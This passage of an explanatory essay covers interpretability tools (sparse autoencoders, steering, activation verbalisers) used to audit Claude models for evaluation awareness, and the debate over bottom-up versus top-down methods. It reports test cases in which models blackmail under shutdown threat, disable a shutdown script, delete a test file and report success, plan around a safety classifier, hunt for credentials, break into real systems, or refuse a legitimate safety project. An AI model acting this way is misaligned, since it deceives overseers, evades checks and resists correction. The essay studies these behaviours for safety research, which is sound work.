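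| Test | Mentioned a test, no steering | Harmful actions, no steering | Highest rate with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

The random features caused a smaller drop in remarks about testing and no harmful actions, which is evidence against the explanation that any strong enough steering makes a model misbehave. The control matches the ten chosen features better than it matches the four dense directions, because the researchers scaled all the features to the same length but let the lengths of the dense directions vary. The research sabotage result is also weak, since a single harmful answer in 50 amounts to 2 percent.

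The researchers repeated the experiment in longer tests, with another model acting as an auditor over many turns. Subtracting the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the fictional-versus-real direction increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. In one scenario, the model managed a mine whose waste was poisoning nearby villages. Without steering, it wrote that the scenario looked like a test and refused to take part. With the feature suppressed, it kept maximising production. Most of the misbehaviour was compliance with harmful instructions, and the model did not begin to pursue harmful goals of its own.

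These results have several possible explanations. The model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Anthropic points out that this would not require strategic deception, since recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The subtracted direction may also represent both test awareness and ethics, so that removing it weakens both. Steering may also have impaired the model's judgement. In one example, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should. The model rarely skips this reasoning when it misbehaves without steering. Finally, making the model less alert to fake or suspicious content may also make it less alert to real fraud.

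The researchers also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. They took 1,000 answers from the earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among answers that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features predicted harmful actions only slightly better than chance. However, all the prompts were honeypots, and a feature that is active on every honeypot could have a large effect on behaviour and still be a poor predictor of which honeypots the model will fail.

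Steering also had a larger effect on the earlier version, in some cases raising its rate of harmful actions on the honeypots above Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that the model's improvement during training came partly from evaluation awareness and partly from changes unrelated to it.

### Choosing features in advance for Claude Opus 4.6

By early 2026, evaluation awareness was also making outside testing harder. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model often remarked that it was being tested, so the early results provided little evidence about its alignment.

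For this model, Anthropic listed concepts in advance, including evaluation awareness, deception and distress. An automated pipeline produced contrasting pairs of prompts for each concept, and the researchers used the pairs to identify the matching features. They then monitored those features on a fraction of the transcripts from post-training, and Claude filtered the flagged transcripts for notable cases.

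One group of evaluation-awareness features was active for a genuine reason in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. Some of these transcripts came from faulty tasks, such as a request to prove a false theorem or use an empty database. The model usually also wrote down its suspicion, so a text search could have found most of these cases.

Another case shows that a feature's label can suggest the wrong explanation. A software tool gave the model the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features for deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model meant to deceive. They built an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another to produce a particular output. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and this result outweighed the tool's answer.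 The deception features became active after the model had written the false report, so they did not cause it, though they may show that the model represented the report as false.

In the evaluation-awareness experiments on Opus 4.6, Anthropic steered only with dense directions, four in all. The controls were directions from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. In the automated audits, only the direction that contrasted testing with conversation clearly increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes stayed near zero.

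Anthropic gave two interpretations. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than its test results suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also check with real users. The steering also did not make the model treat the tests as real. In the blackmail scenario, it almost eliminated the model's remarks about testing, but a tool that describes activations in words still detected signs of test awareness in many transcripts.

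### Three kinds of evidence on Claude Mythos Preview

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview combines features with two other ways of reading activations. The first is a set of emotion vectors, which are dense directions that the researchers computed from stories about characters who feel a particular emotion. The second is an activation verbaliser, which describes an activation in words, like the activation oracles in AuditBench.

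Anthropic also monitored training on a larger scale than before:

1. Choose features for a list of concepts using contrasting pairs, and add others that stood out in individual transcripts.
2. Sample training transcripts at intervals, and record each feature's highest activity in each one.
3. Flag a transcript if this value is in the top 1 percent of a reference set.
4. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and discard those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
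5. Have people read the most worrying groups.

Much of the assessment depends on the fourth step, because if training transcripts resemble the reference set, every feature flags about 1,000 out of 100,000 transcripts, even when the model behaves well.

In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the computer's files for its scoring criteria. In another, the model was supposed to delete files but lacked the tool to do so because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Emptying the files was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions.

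Features and the verbaliser sometimes suggested different explanations. In one case, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the classifier was right, then planned a workaround in which the user would add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. The verbaliser's output described the workaround as a legitimate solution. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked whether the model was getting round a check, but not whether it represented this as wrong. Someone with only the feature labels could easily have inferred that the model was knowingly doing something wrong.

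In another case, the model was told to fix five failing tests without changing any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10 percent of the tokens and mentioned a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". Features for rule-breaking were active, but no feature for graders was. Anthropic suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

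The absence of an active feature is therefore weak evidence. Anthropic had relied on such an absence when it assessed Opus 4.6, which had refused to help with a legitimate safety project and given a confusing reason. The researchers wondered whether the reason was a cover story, and were partly reassured because no new concealment features became active when the model gave it.

Steering also showed that a feature can have opposite effects in different circumstances. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Subtracting a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model do the task by ordinary means. Adding the feature also reduced the searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other transcripts, adding a moderate amount of the feature increased the bad behaviour, and adding more suppressed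 it. Anthropic attributes this to the feature representing both the risky action and disapproval of it. When a monitor detects this feature, the model may therefore be starting a harmful action or about to refuse.

### Would emotions give a warning?

Emotion vectors could also warn that a model is about to do harm, and Anthropic proposed monitoring them for spikes in desperation or panic. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that it was about to be shut down, as well as something compromising about the executive in charge. According to The Decoder, it chose blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Adding the vector for despair raised that rate, and adding one for calm lowered it.

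The results for Mythos Preview show how such an alarm could fail. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. The researchers cut each transcript off just before the harmful step and had the model continue from there, with and without steering. Adding vectors for peaceful and relaxed states made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while adding vectors for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, too, positive emotions were more active and negative ones less active before a destructive action than before a harmless pause to think, so an alarm set for panic would have been less likely to go off just before the damage.

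Whether a model shows signs of distress when it causes harm probably depends on why it causes the harm. The email assistant faced a threat, while the coding assistant was trying to get past an obstacle. A model that carried out a harmful plan calmly might give no emotional signal. Monitoring emotion vectors would also produce false alarms, because the vectors respond to the user's situation too. Anthropic found that the fear vector became more active as the drug dose a user described taking became larger and more dangerous. Alarm is appropriate in that case and wouldn't mean that the model was causing harm.

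### Too many features to read

An autoencoder lists active features separately for every token, so if 100 are active at each token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 feature activations. Many of them concern grammar or particular words. Comparing features across contrasting prompts reduces the number, but only for concepts that someone has thought to test.

Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson describe another solution in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), published in June. They average the activations over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the model, and train an autoencoder on the averages:

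x̄ = (1/n) Σₜ xₜ

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and n is the number of tokens in the turn. If 100 features are active in the average, the 500-token reply produces 100 feature values to read instead of 50,000.

The two kinds of autoencoder were compared on a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic. The strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

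A language model then judged both sets of features in two ways:

| Test | Turn-averaged | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out the right turn from ten, using its features | 74% | 95% |
| Preferred as a complete description of the turn | 77% | 23% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on the first test. Ordinary features did better there because they often correspond to exact words in the turn, which help identify it but reveal little about its overall character. The second test measures the judge's preference, not whether an auditor finds more faults. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary.

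Averaging over a turn is likely to hide brief events, such as deleting a file or adding a line of malicious code, which can take just a few tokens. If a feature's direction has a strength of 10 at five tokens of a 1,000-token turn and is absent elsewhere, its strength in the average is only 0.05, which the encoder may treat as zero. Turn averages therefore seem better suited to describing a conversation than to finding one bad step in it. The monitoring of Mythos Preview avoided this problem by using each feature's highest activity.

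### Putting activations into words

The other response is to do without a fixed list of features. The verbaliser for Mythos Preview came from a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a month later. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a piece of text. It consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study:

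1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation R(z).
3. Training reduces the average error, ‖h − R(z)‖². The reconstructor learns directly from the error, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

This objective does not require the description to be readable or true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language. The reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations after training on the summaries, and 60 to 80 percent after full training.

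Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to steer Claude Opus 4.6. When the model read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The steering succeeded about half the time, and in one success the model ended the couplet with "mouse".

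Descriptions are easier to read than lists of features, but they can contain false details. Given a passage about a dynasty, for example, the verbaliser may name a king whom the passage does not mention. The researchers found that the general theme was usually right and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens.

The most important use so far is to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't express. Anthropic applied the verbaliser to Mythos Preview at the start of each model turn, after removing audits that openly mentioned testing. Anthropic found some awareness in 7.6 percent of turns, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4 percent. It found unspoken awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work. A dense probe for the same concept was noisy, and its results matched the verbaliser's only weakly.

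Nobody can check these figures directly, because there is no independent record of what the model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method indirectly by rewriting test scenarios to be more realistic, and it reported less awareness, as expected if it works. But the verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might infer from an activation representing a request to buy uranium on an illegal marketplace that the scenario is a safety test, even if the audited model has not made that inference. In that case, it would also report less awareness when the scenarios were more realistic.

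Stronger evidence comes from a task with a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent use the verbaliser to investigate the model from Anthropic's auditing game. The agent found the cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents with the baseline tools, and it could do so without the training data, which had been crucial to the human teams. However, researchers had deliberately planted the objective in the model.

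### Did the findings change any decisions?

Some safety assessments affected training. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed problems it found while monitoring Mythos Preview, though it does not say which ones. It never used feature activity directly as a training signal. Doing so could teach a model to avoid activating the features without behaving any better.

The verbaliser's descriptions also helped researchers find a fault in the training data for Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native speaker. In the training data, the researchers found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

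No system card describes a case in which a feature alone stopped or delayed a release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public, but the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes this to the model's ability to find security flaws. Before allowing staff to use the model as an agent, Anthropic ran a 24-hour assessment with its alignment, interpretability and security teams. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment chapter, this assessment missed the most concerning behaviours.

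Simpler methods found several of the same problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's growing awareness of tests was already visible in its replies. The researchers also detected it with a method that uses only the scores a model gives to each possible next token:

amplified score = new + α (new − old)

If the final model gives a word a score of 2 and an earlier model gives it 1, then with α = 1 the amplified score is 3. Text generated from the amplified scores exaggerates whatever has changed between the two models. This text mentioned tests more often than the final model's own text, and often sooner. An automated audit of Opus 4.6's behaviour, rather than a feature, first revealed that the model misreported tool results.

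For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to explain why some faults had become more common during post-training. Features helped little, because their effects changed during training and had no clear relation to the changes in their activity. In some cases, searching the training data for a telltale phrase or command directly found examples that had reinforced the behaviour. The internal methods mostly added evidence about things the model did not write down, such as its awareness of tests and the considerations behind a harmful action.

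Later system cards report similar findings. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Anthropic also reports that it released Claude Mythos 5 knowing that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that it internally represents these actions as transgressive while taking them.

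Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The change therefore came from observed behaviour. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that models behave more carefully when they believe they are being tested, but this belief can also make them more reckless.

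Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's overall case, including the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The alignment assessment is one of four grounds for this claim, along with Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, and an examination of how it trained the current models. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

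METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these assessments. It received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 for its review of that report (METR, 2026). In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August case. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not repeat any experiments on the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change.

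METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They took it on before Anthropic published an update on independent evaluators, and they had less access to information than that update describes. Reviewers working on these terms can test Anthropic's reasoning but have to trust its measurements. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

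## Do these results favour bottom-up or top-down methods?

Researchers disagree about which kind of interpretability deserves credit for these results. Some count steering and auditing with features as a success for bottom-up methods, which start from the model's parts. Others see it as top-down work that gets its directions from an unusual source, or think the two labels no longer describe different things. The answer affects funding, and whether people should expect a full account of how a model works or settle for tools that don't need one.

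### The case for bottom-up methods

People who read Golden Gate Claude as a bottom-up success rely on an argument like this:

1. A method is bottom-up if it takes the model apart before anyone names a concept to look for.
2. Sparse autoencoders do this, because their training uses no labels.
3. The resulting features can steer and classify, and some of them stand for things nobody had thought to name.
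4. When a feature proves useful, the method that produced it deserves the credit.

Premise 3 is well supported for discovery. The OpenAI researchers who studied emergent misalignment had not set out to look for understatement, and Jiralerspong and Bricken did not expect a feature that controls refusals over copyright. The evidence from steering is weaker because, although features beat dense directions in five of Anthropic's seven comparisons, the researchers had chosen cases where a feature already worked.

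Premise 4 gives too much credit to the training. The autoencoder supplied 34 million directions, and a person who already had the bridge in mind picked one. One way to divide the credit is to ask what we would lose without the autoencoder. We would probably lose little in the case of the bridge, since anyone can write sentences about it and average the activations, but we would not have thought to look for understatement.

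It is also doubtful that features are the model's parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger autoencoders add concepts that smaller ones missed. They may also learn narrower features that combine several concepts, because this makes the description sparser.

This happens because the training loss penalises the total activity of the features, multiplied by λ. Suppose "red" has the direction (1, 0), "car" has the direction (0, 1), and the activation for a red car is (1, 1). Two separate features, each with an activity of 1, incur a penalty of 2λ. A single "red car" feature with the direction (1, 1), scaled to unit length, rebuilds the same activation with an activity of √2 and a penalty of √2 λ. If the autoencoder has room for the combined feature, training will favour it, even if the model itself handles colours and vehicles separately.

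A direction can be useful without being one of the basic units the model computes with. The results therefore support only a weaker conclusion, that it is worth searching for directions without labels. They leave open whether anyone has found those units.

### The case for top-down methods

The opposite argument starts from what researchers did with the features:

1. Bottom-up research aims to explain behaviour by the mechanisms that produce it.
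2. Most practical work with features traced no mechanism. Researchers added a direction and read the output, or trained a classifier.
3. People chose the concept, using prompts, tags or a list they had drawn up in advance.
4. They judged success by how well they could control or predict the output.

On this view, features are one more source of directions for representation engineering. Neel Nanda and colleagues, who spent much of 2024 working on autoencoders, take a similar view in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They write that autoencoders have far too much approximation error to count as reverse engineering and "are about representations not mechanisms".

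Premise 2 has exceptions. Only an attribution graph revealed why Claude Opus 4.6 had misreported a tool's answer. SHIFT also relied on a circuit, although deleting gendered words from the text worked better. Premise 3 is false for the discoveries that support the bottom-up argument.

Premise 4 is true but doesn't distinguish the two approaches, because bottom-up researchers also test their explanations by intervening. Sharkey and colleagues list engineering goals among the ways to check a description of a component. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that Anthropic's work uses steering both as a way to make models safer and as the check on whether a feature's label is right.

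This double role is a problem when steering is unreliable. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt repeated feature steering on Llama 3.1 and found that the outcome depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. A failed attempt could therefore mean that the feature's label is wrong or just that the strength is wrong. They recommend that researchers focus less on interpreting internal representations and more on reliably predicting and controlling what a model writes.

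### Autoencoders as a bottom-up failure

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott also favour top-down methods in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), but they class autoencoders as bottom-up and count them among a series of failures of that approach. Hendrycks co-authored the 2023 paper on representation engineering.

Their main argument is that language models are complex systems, which scientists rarely understand by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by tracking molecules. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

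Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. Visualisations of single neurons were often hard to interpret. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but it performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. They conclude that funders should scale the work down and that safety plans should assume it will fail.

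The objection about complexity is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model, but a monitor or an audit may need only a few features. Representation engineering also has the problem of leaving out unusual cases, since a single direction for honesty is an even shorter description than a list of features.

Classifying feature steering as bottom-up is hard to defend. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe representation engineering, a top-down approach, as finding meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons, and a feature's direction is such a pattern. If feature steering counts as top-down when it works and bottom-up when it fails, none of its results can count against top-down methods. Supporters of bottom-up research can make the same mistake by counting Golden Gate Claude as a bottom-up success and blaming every negative result on a badly trained autoencoder. A fair comparison has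 to classify the method before anyone knows the result.

One reader of the essay replied that representation engineering and autoencoders could coexist as safety methods, and cited Golden Gate Claude as an encouraging result. The reader suggested that Hendrycks was probably arguing about where to invest. Zou and colleagues had taken a milder position in 2023, writing that the two approaches can overlap and that researchers should pursue both.

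### The case against the labels

Another response is that the contrast between bottom-up and top-down methods no longer describes what either group does. The argument assumes that people guide autoencoders more than the word "unsupervised" suggests, and that top-down methods need less human guidance than their name implies.

Potts points out that supervision enters autoencoder research through the choice of settings and training text, which supports the premise about autoencoders. He also doubts that the search is as open as people say, because researchers fix the number of features in advance and nobody has shown that training reliably finds a model's most general or most common concepts. If a concept is missing, the only way to look for it with an autoencoder is to change the set-up and retrain.

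Researchers also use labels to decide which autoencoder is better. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* follows a test from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), using eight labelled datasets to check whether an autoencoder's features can detect concepts the researchers expected a good autoencoder to find. A team that keeps the design that scores best on such a test is selecting for concepts people already have.

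By contrast, Zou and colleagues use no labels by default and supply the concept only in the wording of the prompt. They consider this an advantage if a model ever represents something more accurately than people understand it, because human labels would carry over human mistakes. They find the direction with principal component analysis, which Sharkey and colleagues list as a way to break a network into parts, so the same calculation is top-down in one paper and bottom-up in the other.

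Each feature's encoder also works like a probe, but its weights are learned from the reconstruction loss rather than from labels. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes an autoencoder as an unsupervised probe that finds directions before anyone defines the properties, the reverse of the usual order in probing.

Some researchers saw the two approaches as complementary from the start. In 2023, one of them trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Llama 2 7B because he found it hard to guess which steering vectors would work. He saw the autoencoder as a way to translate activations into concepts, and steering as a way to translate them back. He also hoped to build circuits by removing features in one layer and measuring the effect on the next. A researcher who had co-written one of the first papers on autoencoders for language models replied that his team was rewriting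 a section to focus more on steering.

This argument is weak because it stretches the word "supervision" too far. Every experiment involves choices about data and settings, but some specify much more than others. A label gives a probe the right answer for one concept in one example, while training on chat transcripts only makes a refusal feature more likely to appear. A useful test is whether the result could have surprised the researcher. Anthropic trained its bioweapons autoencoders on text with extra biology in it, and one of the most influential features turned out to be about academic formatting. Methods do differ in how much the researcher specifies in advance, but the difference is one of degree and can change from one step of a project to the next.

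### Hard cases

Zou and colleagues define the two approaches by what a method studies, and Sharkey and colleagues by where it starts. Applying both definitions to methods that researchers use gives these results:

| Method | By what it studies | By where it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a difference of averages | Top-down | Top-down |
| Steering with one feature | Top-down | Bottom-up |
| Probe trained on features | Top-down | Mixed |
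| Features traced into a circuit | Bottom-up | Bottom-up |

In the toy reviews from the first section, the difference of averages was (3, 1). Suppose an autoencoder for the same model had a feature with the direction (0.95, 0.32), which is (3, 1) scaled to length 1. Adding either vector, scaled to the same length, would give the same activation and therefore the same text. No steering test could then favour one method over the other.

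The choice of method still affects how much work is needed, and agreement between methods is useful evidence. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applied both an autoencoder and principal component analysis to a physics model. Both found a similar structure related to brightness and data quality, although the autoencoder separated properties that the principal component mixed. This agreement suggests that the structure is in the model's representation and not an artifact of the autoencoder.

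**A probe trained on features.** Here the autoencoder supplies the inputs, and labels decide how much each one counts. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) tested this on a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. These are the F1 scores for detecting two common local shapes in the main part of the model:

| Shape | Probe on raw activations | Best single feature |
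|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Strand | 0.82 | 0.51 |

A probe trained on all the features together recovered about 97 percent of the raw probe's score in this part of the model, and about 82 percent in the part that generates the final structure. The autoencoder therefore kept most of the information but spread it over many features. Anyone who tested only the best feature would conclude that the autoencoder had largely failed to represent the concept of a strand.

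**A dense direction split into features.** If we average an autoencoder's description of each activation over the positive examples, do the same for the negative ones and subtract, the constant term cancels:

m = Σᵢ Δfᵢ dᵢ + Δε

Here m is the difference of averages, Δfᵢ is the difference in feature i's average activity, and Δε is the difference in the average error. Every such dense direction is thus a weighted sum of feature directions plus a remainder. If "food" is 2.25 more active in positive reviews and "praise" 1.25 more active, then, with no error,

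(3, 1) = 2.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8)

The direction meant to represent positive reviews is made up more of food features than praise features. Someone who wanted a friendlier model could keep the praise features and drop the rest. In this example, a person chose the concept and labelled the reviews, and the autoencoder showed what the labels had picked up.

However, the split depends on the autoencoder. Three parts "food" and one part "legal language", with the direction (0, 1), also add up to (3, 1). Potts makes the general point that even a perfect reconstruction with a fixed number of active features does not determine what the features are. Here, a penalty on activity favours food and praise, whose total activity is 3.5, over food and legal language, whose total is 4. A TopK autoencoder limits only the number of active features, which is two in both splits, so it does not favour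 either.

Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced GPT-2 small's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions. Performance fell by 10 percent when the autoencoder was trained on text for the task in question, and by 40 percent when it was trained on general text. However, the task-trained autoencoder is less useful for open-ended discovery, because someone has to choose the task before training it.

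In *Position* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues describe an Anthropic study of how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, a feature for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit", the word that would end the line, were active. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. In the same study, the sum 36 + 59 activated one feature for a final digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus 50, which together gave 95.

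These are bottom-up results by either definition. They explain how the model arrives at an output, which steering alone cannot do. But the features are imperfect parts. To change the model's answer to a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the researchers multiplied the features for Texas by −2 and those for China by 8. One reader pointed out that multiplying the Texas features by zero should have been enough if they had captured the concept cleanly.

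### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues instead distinguish tasks by whether the concept has already been specified. They argue that autoencoders may be a poor choice for acting on a concept that someone has already named, but are especially good at finding concepts that nobody has specified. These can be ordinary concepts whose relevance is unknown. For example, a researcher may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

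Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses about a collection of texts:

1. Train an autoencoder on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole text, such as a headline.
2. Select the features that best predict an outcome, such as the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model label those features. Each label becomes a hypothesis about what attracts readers.
4. Check every headline for the concept directly, and test whether it predicts clicks.

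This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, prompting a language model, or the same procedure without the autoencoder. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

Because of the fourth step, an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in monitoring. A feature that is active on only half of the headlines that express surprise can still suggest the right hypothesis, because the test uses new labels and not the feature's activity. A monitor built on the same feature would miss half of those headlines.

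Results from earlier sections offer a rough test of the distinction:

| Task | Concept named in advance? | Did features beat simpler methods? |
|---|---|---|
| 113 classification tasks | Yes | No |
| Steering in AxBench | Yes | No, though better selection narrowed the gap |
| Personal data at Rakuten | Yes | Yes, compared with raw probes |
| Explaining clicks on headlines | No | Yes |
| Finding the planted documents | No | No, a text search did as well |
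| Hidden behaviours in AuditBench | No | No |

The distinction is right for three of the six tasks, which is still better than the old labels can do. Every task involves a sparse autoencoder, so whether we call autoencoders bottom-up or top-down, all six get the same label, which cannot explain why their results differ.

Peng and colleagues accept that features can be useful for known concepts, and they cite the Rakuten system and the improved selection of steering features as positive results. AuditBench is a more serious problem for their position, because features should do well at tasks like finding an unknown tendency.

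One likely reason for the failure is that the AuditBench agent could rank features only by their strength on general prompts. The headline study could rank them by how well they predicted clicks, and the work on emergent misalignment could compare two models or good and bad answers. Discovery therefore seems to need both an autoencoder that has learned the concept and a signal that separates relevant features from the rest.

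The comparison may also overstate how well features work for discovery, because the baselines there are often weaker. Prompting and probes are strong, well-tested baselines for known concepts, but several discovery results, including the understatement feature, had no baseline.

The pattern extends beyond language. In the protein model, supervised probes were better wherever labels existed. But a companion study of the same autoencoders found features for functional patterns missing from SwissProt, a standard protein database, so nobody could have trained a probe on labels for them.

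### The pragmatic vision

Nanda and colleagues reached a similar view of autoencoders, and also stopped treating the kind of method as important. Their team at Google DeepMind previously aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a task on current models that measures progress on it, and uses whatever method works.

They call a measurable stand-in for a goal a proxy task. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently under test, a proxy task is to suppress test-aware behaviour in a current model. They also recommend "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing more complicated methods only when these fail.

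In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

Nanda and colleagues also sort research in a way that ignores where a direction came from:

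| | To understand behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability | Steering and monitoring |
| Uses only inputs and outputs | Black-box interpretability | Ordinary machine learning |

The same feature can appear in two of these boxes. Clamping the bridge feature for a public demonstration belongs in the top right, and using the rabbit feature to explain a rhyme belongs in the top left. The team used to work only in the top left and now works in every box except the bottom right.

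They regret measuring progress in 2024 by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations from few features, and they could not say how much a given reduction in error mattered. They learned more from practical tasks, where the results often contradicted their expectations. They had expected features to make classifiers more robust, and say they would have predicted that features would make it easier to steer against an abstract concept such as evaluation awareness. But they note that the best method in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a dense direction from a single pair of prompts.

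That example does not perfectly fit Nanda and colleagues' own advice. They say the Sonnet work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work at Anthropic, told them that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. Nanda and colleagues reply that his team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so it can make interesting findings more easily. They advise most researchers to explore for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that tests what they have found.

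One commenter objected that important science rarely starts from a plan for its use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the compromise of keeping the tools of interpretability but judging them by a chosen downstream measure.

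A measure can mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie. It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. They suggest continuing to look for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal. This takes some understanding of how the detector works, so such understanding remains useful even to a team that judges itself by results.

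### What the contrast still decides

The distinction between bottom-up and top-down methods matters most for claims that something is absent from a model. Researchers can use a probe to look only for signs of dangers they have already identified. To rule out every hidden plan, they would need a nearly complete account of what the model represents and computes, and only bottom-up research aims for one.

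Sharkey and colleagues argue that models may rely on concepts people don't have. Their example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock, using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this strategy only after the model had learned it, so nobody would have thought to train a probe for it beforehand.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, one participant roughly estimates that an explanation must account for at least about 98 percent of GPT-4's performance, measured against a very simple predictor, to describe anything better than GPT-3.5. In this view, a less complete explanation could cover only abilities that were never dangerous. The other participant doubts that the threshold is so high, because the important differences between the two models may lie in a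 few specific places. Current autoencoders are far from this standard, as the test with GPT-4's reconstructed activations showed.

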